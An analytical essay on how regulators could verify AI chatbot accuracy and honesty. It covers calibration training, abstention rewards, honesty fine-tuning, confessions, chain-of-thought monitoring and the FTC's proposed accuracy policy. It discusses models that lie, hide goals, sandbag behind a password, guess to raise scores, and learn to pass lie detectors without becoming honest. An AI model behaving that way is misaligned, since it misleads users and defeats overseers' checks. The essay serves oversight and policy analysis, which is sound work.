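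The GPT-4 result is now mainly of historical interest, and evidence on later models is mixed. Damani and colleagues cite studies from 2025 in which reinforcement learning left models overconfident, reasoning models became more overconfident as they reasoned longer, and training for reasoning often made models worse at declining unanswerable questions. But Michael and colleagues found that models marketed for reasoning were far better calibrated than ordinary chat models when estimating how long people would live. These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of preference training, because commercial models differ in many other ways and providers rarely publish the details. To find out whether a current chatbot is overconfident, a regulator has to test that chatbot.

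### Right-or-wrong grading and the threshold for guessing

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers removes raters' preference for confident prose from the reward. But the usual grading scheme gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score and can't lower it.

A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs *c* points and an abstention earns 0. If the chance of being right is *p*, then:

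> expected score for answering = p − c(1 − p)

Answering beats abstaining only if this is more than 0, which is the case when *p* exceeds *c* ÷ (1 + *c*):

| Penalty for a wrong answer (*c*) | Answer only if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues propose the same scheme. Their paper gives a penalty of 2 as the example for a 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of about 67%.

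Two hypothetical health chatbots can each correctly answer 600 of 1,000 questions and have a 30% chance of guessing right on each of the others. Each correct answer earns 1 point. One chatbot abstains on the remaining 400 questions and scores 600. The other guesses, gets 120 of them right and 280 wrong, and scores 720 if errors carry no penalty. With a penalty of 1 point per error, it would score 440, less than the first. With a penalty of 3 points, it would score −120.

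Most popular tests favour a model that guesses over one that admits it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions may lead it to score "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains fabrications. A provider that trains its chatbot to do well on such tests will teach it to guess, even if the provider also works to reduce errors in other ways.

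Kalai and colleagues would therefore add the penalty for wrong answers to established benchmarks and state it in the instructions for each question, as some university entrance exams in India do. One system can then be the best whatever the penalty, by answering only when its chance of being right is high enough for that penalty. When the penalty is secret, a cautious system and a bold one may each suit a different penalty, so nobody can say which is better.

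This also gives a regulator a test that doesn't require the chatbot to state percentages or the regulator to have access to the network. The regulator could ask a chatbot the same kind of drug question with announced thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. At 90%, more than nine in ten of the answers the chatbot chooses to give should be right, and it should decline more questions than at 50%. To catch a chatbot that declines nearly everything, the regulator would also have to tell it to guess on the questions it declined and count how many it gets right.

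Developers can build the same incentive into training. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing, the reward for abstaining equals the confidence above which answering is worthwhile. With a reward of 0.75 for "I don't know", a model does better by answering only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining considerably reduced the number of wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Changing the reward directly controlled the trade-off between making fewer errors and giving more right answers. The clearest results came from mathematics problems, where a program can check every answer, so they are only weak evidence about medical advice.

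### Training on a scoring rule

A reward for abstaining teaches a model when to stay silent, but a patient may prefer an answer with an accurate figure attached. Damani and colleagues trained models to give an answer followed by a percentage, and rewarded both:

> reward = correctness − (stated confidence − correctness)²

The reward is correctness (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) minus the Brier score. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of *p*, which gives an expected reward of *p*². For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.36 if the model states 60% confidence and 0.27 if it states 90%.

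The point for correctness removes the incentive to give a wrong answer on purpose. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns 0, while the best answer with an accurate 60% earns 0.36 on average. Damani and colleagues prove that this works for the Brier score but not for every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score fails because its penalties have no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier score, the same best answer would earn about −0.07 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberate error.

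Their main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and 20,000 questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. The researchers removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had incomplete information. They compared four versions. One was the pretrained model, and another had ordinary right-or-wrong training. The third kept the ordinary model's answers but took its confidence from a separate model trained to judge them. The last learned from the combined reward. They then tested all four on six other sets of questions, ranging from trivia to graduate-level science:

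| Version | Accuracy, training task | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Ordinary training produced an expected calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, exactly what a model would score if it were right 63% of the time and always said "100%". On the training task, calibration was still better than the pretrained model's, but only because the model got more questions right. On other subjects, accuracy barely rose and calibration got worse.

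The combined reward reduced accuracy very little and nearly eliminated the calibration error on the training task. On the other tasks, an average gap of 21 percentage points remained, which is far too much for a health chatbot. A provider could not show that its chatbot is calibrated about drug interactions by pointing to calibration training on another subject. The model is also small and older than the larger systems of 2025, so a leading provider might get quite different numbers.

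In an experiment with mathematics problems, the combined reward reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, again with almost no loss of accuracy. When the researchers first showed the model 500 written examples of how to analyse uncertainty, the error fell to 0.08, and on other subjects it was also the lowest of any version. But accuracy on those subjects was only 43.8%, compared with 52.5% after ordinary training, so a regulator that looked only at calibration would have chosen a less accurate version.

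The improvement came mostly from the reward. Telling the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a figure reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even when the researchers told it to skip the analysis.

### Does internal confidence improve as well?

A model that states more accurate confidence figures might have become better at assessing its answers, or it might have learned to report an assessment it was already making. It might also have picked up habits that happen to score well, such as giving lower figures for questions about obscure people. These possibilities are hard to tell apart from the model's outputs alone.

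The results from Damani and colleagues show that the retrained model did not simply state the same cautious confidence figure every time, which would have given an AUROC of 0.50. It reached 0.68 on subjects it had not trained on, so its figures carried some information about which answers were right.

Scoring-rule training may have taught the model to state something that its probabilities already showed. In the model with ordinary training, stated confidence was useless as a guide to accuracy. But the average probability that model gave to the words of its answer had an AUROC of 0.72 on the same questions, slightly higher than the retrained model's stated confidence. Those probabilities were far too high as a measure of certainty, because the model had usually settled on an answer in its reasoning before writing it down, but they still tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong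 ones.

This explanation fits the mathematics results less well. There, the ordinary model's answer probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.52, while a simple probe on its activations reached 0.65 and the retrained model's stated confidence reached 0.67. The probe and probability results all come from the ordinary model, so they can't show whether retraining changed the model's internal confidence.

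The consistency of the retrained model's confidences is indirect evidence about whether they reflect a real assessment. On the training task, its confidences in different answers to the same question added up to about 100%, as they should. On other tasks the totals were often above 100%, though closer to it than the ordinary model's. This looks like a real assessment that becomes unreliable outside the training task, but a sufficiently good set of habits could produce the same pattern.

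A better experiment would take internal readings before and after scoring-rule training and check whether the model's stated confidence tracks them. It would then alter the internal representation and check whether the stated confidence also changed. A calibration rule doesn't have to wait for that experiment, but scoring-rule training could not yet serve as proof of compliance with a rule that required a chatbot to report its internal confidence.

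### Honesty fine-tuning and confessions

Confidence figures do not help when a chatbot can answer correctly but has a reason to give a different answer. Developers can address this by fine-tuning the model on examples of honest behaviour. Wang and colleagues raised average honesty from 27% to 52% by training models to admit lies they had already told and to describe their deceptive instructions when a user asked about them. Training on the descriptions alone worked best for making models answer honestly, while training on the admissions alone worked best for detecting lies.

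Three of the five test models had learned to lie through earlier fine-tuning, so any further training might have made them forget that behavior. To check, the researchers also fine-tuned models on computer code, ordinary instructions and web text, and found that training on the honesty data worked clearly better.

Results varied widely around the average. With an honesty prompt added, the trained models were honest in roughly 80% of cases or more in three settings: under pressure to misstate facts, with users who seemed to intend harm, and when asked about an encrypted instruction. The model that solved maths problems only with a password recovered 58% of its hidden ability. The model with a hidden goal improved least, revealing the goal in 36% of cases after honesty training, compared with 10% with prompting alone. The confession examples resemble the prompts in which a role puts the model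 under pressure, so the good result on those prompts is weaker evidence of general honesty than it appears.

These tests do provide some evidence about the models' internal states. The honesty examples contained no answers to the test questions, so when the models began to answer correctly, they must have been using information they already had. The tests don't show whether honesty training changes what a model believes.

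OpenAI also published research in 2025 on training models to confess. Any such training depends on how a confession affects the model's reward. Suppose a health chatbot earns 1 point for an answer that a grader accepts, and the developer takes the point away if the chatbot later admits that it guessed. The chatbot then scores best by denying every guess that the grader missed. If the developer leaves the first reward alone and scores the confession separately for accuracy, the chatbot loses no points by admitting the guess. An inspector assessing a provider's confession training should therefore ask how it rewards both answers and confessions.

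The developer still needs a way to know whether a confession is accurate. This is easy if the developer planted the misbehaviour, for example by instructing the chatbot to favour one medicine, but hard if the chatbot misbehaved for reasons nobody knows. A regulator can measure how often a chatbot confesses in planted cases and how often it confesses to things it did not do. The more ordinary conversations differ from the planted ones, the less the regulator can infer about them from these rates.

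### When a measurement becomes a reward

Suppose a regulator has a detector that honest systems pass 90% of the time and dishonest ones 30%. If half of all systems are honest, a system that passes has a 75% chance of being honest. Now suppose developers start rewarding systems during training for passing, and the pass rates rise to 99% for honest systems and 90% for dishonest ones. A pass then raises the chance that a system is honest from 50% to only 52%.

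The detector and the regulator's procedure haven't changed, but the result has lost its value because systems now pass for a reason other than honesty. Models that developers train against a detector may learn to satisfy it. Training might also have made some systems more honest, but regulators can no longer tell from the pass rate how many. Wang and colleagues likewise write that a good lie detector could help to train an honest model, but only if it is robust enough to train against. Even a perfect detector would leave the problem of strategic delusion unsolved.

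This objection doesn't apply to every reward. Damani and colleagues trained their model on the Brier score, and a calibration rule could use the same score to test it. The test would still be informative because the rule targets the match between stated confidence and results. A model that achieves this match on new questions has complied, however it learned to.

An honesty rule differs because its target, what the model believes, can't be observed directly. A probe reading, an answer to a neutral question and a confession are indirect evidence of a belief, and training can change this evidence without changing the belief. The same is true of evidence about a model's internal confidence. If a law required stated confidence to match a probe's reading, and a developer trained the model by rewarding that match, the two numbers would agree but an inspector would learn little about the model's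 internal confidence. Training undermines a rule much less when a regulator can test compliance against the facts than when it has only indirect evidence.

Training on published test questions also spoils them as evidence, but a regulator can easily replace them with new questions. There is no similar way to get a new set of internal activations.

### Keeping some measurements out of training

A developer can keep a measurement useful by never using it as a reward. The clearest current example is the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they answer. If a health chatbot's reasoning mentions a listed drug interaction but its answer calls the drugs safe, an inspector has evidence that no reference work could supply. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about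 a system's behaviour, such as deception. It found that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor, and that asking them follow-up questions can make monitoring easier still.

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for training its most advanced models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls them initial and expects them to change.

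OpenAI already had a policy of this kind and had broken it by accident. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, by OpenAI staff, discloses that graders saw the reasoning during some of the training of several released models. It reports no clear reduction in monitorability but does not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Anthropic made similar mistakes, exposing the reasoning in 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for three models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* treats these mistakes as a failure of procedure.

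OpenAI let Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine a draft of its findings. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with them. OpenAI had shown that access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the grades, and that the monitorability score stayed fairly constant. For one model, it also repeated the training without the error. The reviewer thought this removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had caused.

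Such a claim is hard to verify. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader handled only 1.5% of the training attempts, but even a tiny influence on each grade could add up over an enormous amount of training, and OpenAI keeps that amount secret for commercial reasons. The comparison of grades was also too coarse to rule out a disagreement of about 1%. Redwood Research found the case reasonable if readers give OpenAI the benefit of the doubt, and "absolutely not convincing" if they assume that it reported selectively. A regulator deciding on a penalty could hardly give OpenAI the benefit of the doubt.

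Keeping graders away from the reasoning may not be enough either. Redwood Research notes that rewarding a model's final answers can also change how it reasons, and that developers train new models partly on text from older ones, which can pass on their flaws. It thinks these influences could plausibly matter more than the accidents did. But OpenAI's earlier study found that reinforcement learning, at the scale used then, did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since found that monitoring becomes harder as models grow more capable, and that it wants monitorability to be the main criterion when developers first cross a shared capability limit. A rule should therefore require regular measurements of whether the reasoning is still informative, not just a promise that nobody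 rewarded it.

OpenAI does some of this voluntarily. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before release. OpenAI has also added monitorability results to the published documentation of older models and released test data and code so that others can run many of the same evaluations. Some of the tests depend on private data, which limits outside checks but also makes those tests harder to train on.

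Withheld tests lose value through repeated use, even if no reward depends on them. Suppose a provider makes 20 versions of a chatbot, each with a true honesty rate of 70%, and tests them all on the same 100 cases. The best version will score about 79% by luck alone. If the provider releases that version and reports its score, the chatbot will look more honest than it is. An inspector can avoid this by retesting the chosen version on cases that weren't used to choose it.

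Outsiders can check whether a provider kept a measurement out of training only if they can see the training records. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes an arrangement from November 2026 under which Apollo Research, one of four outside assessors, will have access to training checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions in training. Apollo will examine, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to work against their developer, and it plans to publish a report on training incentives. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how omissions affect its conclusions. The assessment concerns subversion, not truthfulness, but the same kind of access would let outsiders check whether a health chatbot's graders had seen its reasoning, or whether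 a detector that a provider cites as evidence had also served as a reward.

The methods leave an inspector with very different things to check:

| Training method | Effect on outputs | Effect on internal readings | What a rule can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The model continues text as people usually write it, common falsehoods included. | Token probabilities roughly match frequencies in text. | Little about the finished product |
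| Human preferences | Familiar misconceptions become rarer, but confident wording may pay. | In GPT-4, token probabilities became less well calibrated. | Truthfulness and stated confidence on fresh questions |
| Right-or-wrong grading | The model gives more right answers and guesses when unsure. | Answer probabilities become too high, though they may still help to identify errors. | Error and abstention rates, including at announced thresholds |
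| Credit for abstaining | Wrong answers become rarer, at some cost in right ones. | Unknown | The same rates, plus how often the model declines questions it could answer |
| Scoring rule | Stated confidence fits accuracy much better on the training subject and somewhat better elsewhere. | Unknown | Calibration and resolution on fresh questions from the relevant subject |
| Honesty fine-tuning and confessions | Models lie less and admit more in tests. | Models use information they already had, but nobody knows whether their beliefs change. | Honesty in planted cases that training did not include |
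| Reward based on a lie detector or on written reasoning | The model passes the detector more often, for whatever reason. | The reading loses value as evidence. | Whether other measurements stayed out of training, if the provider opens its records |

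## Can a rule target what developers train for or claim about accuracy?

Suppose training records show that graders gave a health chatbot extra reward for recommending one manufacturer's medicines. An inspector can object to this without knowing what the chatbot believes, because the provider chose the reward. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, proposed to treat such choices as deception if companies hide them from users (*Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026).

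The proposal goes back to Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025. He told the FTC to address state laws that require companies to alter, in the FTC's (2026) words, the "truthful outputs of AI models". Both commissioners voted to publish the draft for comment. According to *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), an analysis by the law firm BCLP, a policy statement is normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can give. It tells companies how the FTC intends to apply existing law and creates no new duties.

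The comment period ended on July 31. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* later reported that the FTC had not said when it might issue a final policy, and none seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

### From advertising to an implied promise

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC must show that a company's representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, and that it is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions. But the FTC does not have to prove that the company deceived any particular consumer, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes in its comment.

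The FTC infers from advertising a partly implicit promise that AI systems "aim to produce the best output possible given technological and resource constraints". PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) lists some of the FTC's examples, including Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The promise concerns what a system aims to do, so a company can keep it even if some answers are wrong.

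On the FTC's theory, a company breaks the promise if it steers its system towards an aim that users neither requested nor expect, without telling them. One example is a developer that trains a model to correct what the developer considers "historical injustices" in the facts. The FTC acknowledges, in a passage quoted in IAPP's *Consumers deserve the truth about AI systems*, that users may expect a balance between accuracy and aims such as brevity, and that some people ask for inaccurate output for entertainment. It considers hidden steering serious because, by one estimate, more than 90% of users do no further fact-checking.

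Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) explains that hallucinations do not violate Section 5 by themselves, because the FTC attributes them to limits of technology and resources rather than to design decisions. A company's motive for steering an AI system's outputs makes no difference, even if it only wants to comply with a state law.

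A company can also keep its hidden aim and stop hiding it. It would have to disclose the aim clearly and conspicuously, so a line in the terms of service would not be enough. The further the system departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be. For a health chatbot, the theory would work out roughly like this:

| What the provider does | Is it deceptive? |
|---|---|
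| It trains the chatbot as well as it can, but the chatbot invents a study. | No, this is a hallucination. |
| It rewards the chatbot for favouring one manufacturer's medicines while advertising "the best answers". | Probably yes. |
| It does the same but mentions the arrangement in its terms of service. | Probably yes. |
| It does the same but displays a clear notice beside every recommendation. | Probably not. |
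| It has the chatbot refuse to help with a cyberattack. | No, the FTC exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity. |

Some errors are hard to classify under this scheme. Grading answers only as right or wrong teaches models to guess. A developer that knows this and keeps the grading because customers like confident answers has arguably put sales ahead of accuracy. The resulting falsehoods are hallucinations, but they also follow from a design decision. Similarly, PPC Land points out that the FTC has not defined the line between steering and the routine safety training that nearly every developer does.

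According to PYMNTS, the FTC has no test to distinguish an honest mistake from a deliberate one. That is a serious problem for anyone who has only the chatbot's answers, but the FTC can demand internal documents, which would probably show any reward for naming one manufacturer's medicines. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also prefers to look at what developers do. The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable* reports that he refuses to describe AI agents as having "wills and desires of their own" and suggested that the developers who instruct them would be liable for harm.

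A company can comply with a rule about what it trains for more easily than with a ban on false answers, because it knows which aims it deliberately built in. It may not know about aims that nobody chose, such as a tendency toward confident wording that the model learned from human raters. A rule could require the company to test for these, as Ayres and Balkin would.

The first step is the weakest. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, objects that slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket" are puffery, obvious exaggeration that consumers do not take seriously. Sayyed, who directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021, notes that under the FTC's 1983 policy, if an implied claim is not evident from an advertisement, the agency needs outside evidence that consumers read it that way, such as a survey. The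 figure on fact-checking shows that people rely on the answers, but not what they assume about how developers trained the system.

The FTC could fill this gap fairly easily by showing a company's advertisements to a few hundred users and asking whether they would expect the chatbot to favour a manufacturer in return for payment. Most people would probably say no. If the survey asked about training that makes a chatbot avoid offensive generalisations, the answers would be much more mixed, and the FTC would have a weaker case for calling that training deceptive.

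### Is there a neutral answer to steer away from?

The FTC's word "steering" suggests that a model would have behaved differently if the developer had left it alone. The advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF make the fullest objection to this in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026). They accept that accuracy is easy to understand for a disease-diagnosis system that developers can test on labelled cases, but say it is harder to define for a system that evaluates job applicants and incoherent when applied to the behaviour of a language model as a whole. A pretrained model is accurate only about text. To make it useful, developers have to decide which answers it should prefer, so there is no finished but unaltered model to compare it with.

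"Accurate" can also mean several things, even for factual questions. IAPP distinguishes a model that faithfully reflects its training data, however skewed, from one whose training data reflect reality. Many requests also have no single best answer. Sayyed mentions requests for advice about a marriage, a persuasive essay and a judgment on a contested historical question. An agency could hardly prove that a chatbot's advice to leave a husband was less accurate than advice to stay.

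The strongest reply on the FTC's side is that consumer law has never applied only to neutral products. A financial adviser's work involves judgment, but clients still want to know if the adviser earns a commission on the fund they are discussing. Sayyed rejects much of the draft but agrees that consumers who use AI for important decisions deserve to know when it pursues objectives materially different from the ones they expect. He also endorses the FTC's views on motive and disclosure, and its exemption for hallucinations. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the think tank FDD similarly treats the integrity of AI systems as a matter of consumer protection, because people now turn to them for financial, legal and medical help.

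An investigator can often do without a neutral baseline by comparing two versions of the same product. Suppose a health chatbot answers 950 of 1,000 questions about drug interactions correctly. After the provider adds a reward for recommending one manufacturer's medicines, it answers 890 correctly. The new version corrects ten old mistakes but makes 70 new ones, 68 of which favour that manufacturer. The provider's choices shaped both versions, but the comparison shows how the added reward changed answers that anyone can look up.

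The method doesn't work for marriage advice, because it can show that the answers changed but not that they got worse. A company can still make a checkable promise about how its system works. Sayyed would limit the FTC's theory to such verifiable matters, for instance whether a system used the sources the company named or avoided data the company said it would not use. If a company promises that advertisers don't influence its chatbot's advice but instructs the chatbot to suggest a sponsor's counselling service, the promise is false whether or not the advice is good.

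The dispute is sharpest over discrimination, because the FTC fears that companies will make accurate systems less accurate to equalise results between groups. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, NCLC, which represents low-income consumers, rejects the idea that removing bias makes a system less accurate. It has a good point where the data are themselves biased.

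Suppose an employer trains a hiring tool to predict which applicants managers will rate highly. Of 100 female applicants, 60 would do the job well, but managers would rate only 45 of those 60 highly. A tool that predicts the ratings perfectly rejects 15 capable women. If the developer corrects for this, the tool will be worse at predicting ratings and better at predicting performance. But if the developer made the tool accept 75 of the 100 just to match the share of men it accepts, it would accept at least 15 women who would not do the job well. The FTC's worry is reasonable in the second case. To tell the cases apart, the FTC would have to ask what the company said its tool predicted.

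### Colorado's law and the claim to override it

Colorado's AI law is the FTC's main example of pressure to steer. The state replaced its original statute in May 2026 with Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, the law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers must supply documentation, and businesses that use the tools must notify the people affected. If someone sues over discrimination that was already illegal, the law divides responsibility between the developer and the business. According to PPC Land, only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

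The FTC reasons that a developer who fears liability for uneven results across protected groups might quietly alter its system's outputs and keep advertising the system as accurate. The three groups answer that a law about documentation, notices and existing kinds of discrimination does not require anyone to suppress accuracy. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Public Comment* is closer to the FTC's view, arguing that laws like Colorado's would force companies to train models in a particular way, add caveats or withhold some outputs. Both descriptions could be right, since a law that never mentions outputs can still give a company that fears liability a reason to change them. However, the law excludes AI systems not intended for these decisions, so it is a poor example of pressure on a chatbot that answers questions about history.

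The FTC also claims that federal law "impliedly" overrides such a state law to the extent that the two conflict. Congress never wrote this into the FTC Act, so a court would have to find either that nobody can obey both laws or that the state law obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve. Sayyed answers that a company can obey both by adjusting its system as Colorado requires and telling users it has done so. This seems right, because the FTC itself accepts disclosure as a cure. The laws would conflict only if the state made companies conceal the change, and the three groups say the FTC has not identified a state law that does this.

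The document's status as a policy statement is another obstacle. In 2010 a federal appeals court threw out a Federal Communications Commission order against the internet provider Comcast that tried to enforce principles from a policy statement. The court held that such statements do not delegate regulatory authority. President Trump's advisers seem to have known this, since Executive Order 14365 asks the FTC for a policy statement in one section and calls for legislation to override state laws in the next. Both sides accept the much narrower point that complying with a state law does not excuse a company for deceiving its customers.

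### Proving an advertised accuracy

A regulator can avoid most of these disputes by starting from a company's express claims. American advertisers must have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them, a duty called substantiation. If a provider advertises that its chatbot "correctly identifies 98% of dangerous drug combinations", it has chosen the standard itself, and the regulator only has to ask for the tests behind the figure.

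Texas applied this approach to hallucinations in 2024. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a system that summarised patients' records and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled the hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled without a fine. Under the settlement, if Pieces advertises such a figure, it must either explain what the figure means and how the company calculated it, or have an independent auditor substantiate its claims.

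It takes a lot of evidence to support a rate that low. Suppose reviewers read a random sample of summaries and find no severe hallucination at all. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, they need a sample of about:

> 3 ÷ r

To support a claim of fewer than one severe error in 100,000 summaries, reviewers would have to check 300,000 and find none. If they found one, they would need to check about 474,000 in total. The result would also depend on what counts as severe and whether the reviewers notice false details in long medical records. A company that had checked only 5,000 summaries and found no severe errors could honestly claim a rate below about one in 1,700.

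The FTC has brought similar cases. DoNotPay advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its answers were as good as a human lawyer's. The company agreed to pay $193,000 in September 2024, and the FTC's order became final in January 2025. Workado sold a tool to detect AI-written text and claimed it was 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the developer had built the model behind it for academic writing, and it was right only 53% of the time on general text. The final order of August 2025 requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence for any such claim. The case shows why a company should have to say what kind of inputs an accuracy figure covers, just as a calibration rule must name its domain.

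These cases concern what companies told their customers. The FTC's treatment of Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant, shows that the current commissioners want to take the same approach in other areas. In 2024 the agency issued an order against Rytr because users could generate fake reviews with its tool, but in December 2025 it set the order aside. In *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, the lawyer Anthony DiResta presents the reversal as a move away from theories that burden innovation, while cases about deceptive claims continue. The proposed statement goes further than those cases, because a slogan and an inferred expectation would be enough to hold a company responsible for what it trained its system to do.

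A rule limited to express claims is weak because a provider can comply by advertising nothing specific. It can call its chatbot "your health companion" and leave patients to assume the rest. Lawmakers could respond by requiring providers to disclose certain figures, as the EU's AI Act does for the accuracy of high-risk systems. The FTC's implied promise also addresses this problem, and it works better for hidden commissions, which no accuracy figure would reveal.

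### What the government can demand as a buyer

Executive Order 14319 sets requirements for federal agencies' models that would be much more doubtful as a law for everyone. Its truth-seeking principle requires models to be truthful, acknowledge uncertainty, and prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. Its ideological neutrality principle forbids developers from deliberately encoding partisan or ideological judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

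The budget office's memorandum M-26-04, Vought's guidance for carrying out the order, makes both principles part of federal contracts. At a minimum, agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable-use policy, resources for users, a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, and a document describing the model, system or data. Neither the order nor the memo sets an error rate that counts as untruthful, so a vendor cannot be sure in advance that its model complies, but it can at least ask the agency and negotiate.

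A government has more freedom when it buys a model, because it is choosing a tool for its own work. A public hospital can buy a chatbot that recommends only medicines on the hospital's list, and nobody would call this censorship of the other medicines. A vendor that dislikes the terms can keep its model as it is and sell it elsewhere. Even Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, which consider the FTC's statement unconstitutional, write that the order "may well be permissible" for models the government itself buys.

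This freedom has limits. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government could not make aid groups adopt an official position as a condition of funding, because the condition reached beyond the funded programme. By the same reasoning, an agency could probably dictate how a model answers the agency's staff but not how the vendor's public chatbot answers everyone else. The two are hard to separate in practice, because if maintaining a second model is expensive, a developer may train one model to satisfy the government and sell it to the public too.

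The order offers vendors a way to comply without changing their models. The guidance was to let them be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. This helps buyers because the document already exists. But a system prompt does not show what training rewarded, so a vendor could disclose all of it without revealing why its model favors one manufacturer's medicines.

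### What the First Amendment leaves to regulate

When a government acts as a regulator rather than a buyer, the US First Amendment limits what it can demand. American courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to display, and how, as the platform's own expression. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think developers' choices about training deserve the same protection. They add that users have a right to receive information, whatever its source. However, *Moody* was about posts by people, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that a platform's use of language models to make such choices could raise a different question.

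*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) tentatively points the other way. A mother sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had talked to its chatbots for months, died by suicide. The federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbots' output was speech, because the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together should count. But she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech.

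If protection depends on human choice, the FTC is targeting something difficult to regulate. A hallucinated birthday expresses nobody's view, so it has a weak claim to protection, but the FTC exempts hallucinations. It wants to examine choices such as a developer's decision to have its model discuss history in a certain way, which is much more like an editor's decision. The reward for naming a sponsor's medicines is also a human decision, but it resembles paid advertising, which governments can regulate more freely.

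Even protected speakers can be liable for fraud. Xavier Alvarez falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor, and in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court struck down the law that made this a crime. The main opinion rejected the government's interest in truthful discourse as sufficient grounds for banning lies, because accepting it would give the government a "broad censorial power". It distinguished such a ban from fraud laws, which cover lies told to gain something of value. *Alvarez* would therefore be an obstacle to a law that punished every false answer from a chatbot, but not to a law against selling a chatbot with a false accuracy figure.

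The case most often quoted against official truth is *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943). Schools had expelled children who refused to salute the flag, and the Supreme Court held that no official can prescribe what shall be orthodox in politics, religion or other matters of opinion. In *Moody*, the Court applied a similar idea to media companies, writing that it is not the government's job "to 'un-bias' what it thinks biased". The three groups use a newspaper as an example of the problem. If an agency announced that newspapers had implicitly promised to report the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideology must change its editing or print a prominent warning, few people would call this consumer protection.

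The comparison with newspapers is persuasive about ideology but less so about money. Readers know that newspapers have editors with opinions, but a patient who asks an AI system about two drugs has no reason to suspect a sponsor. And if a newspaper secretly took payment for a favourable product review, the FTC could already act.

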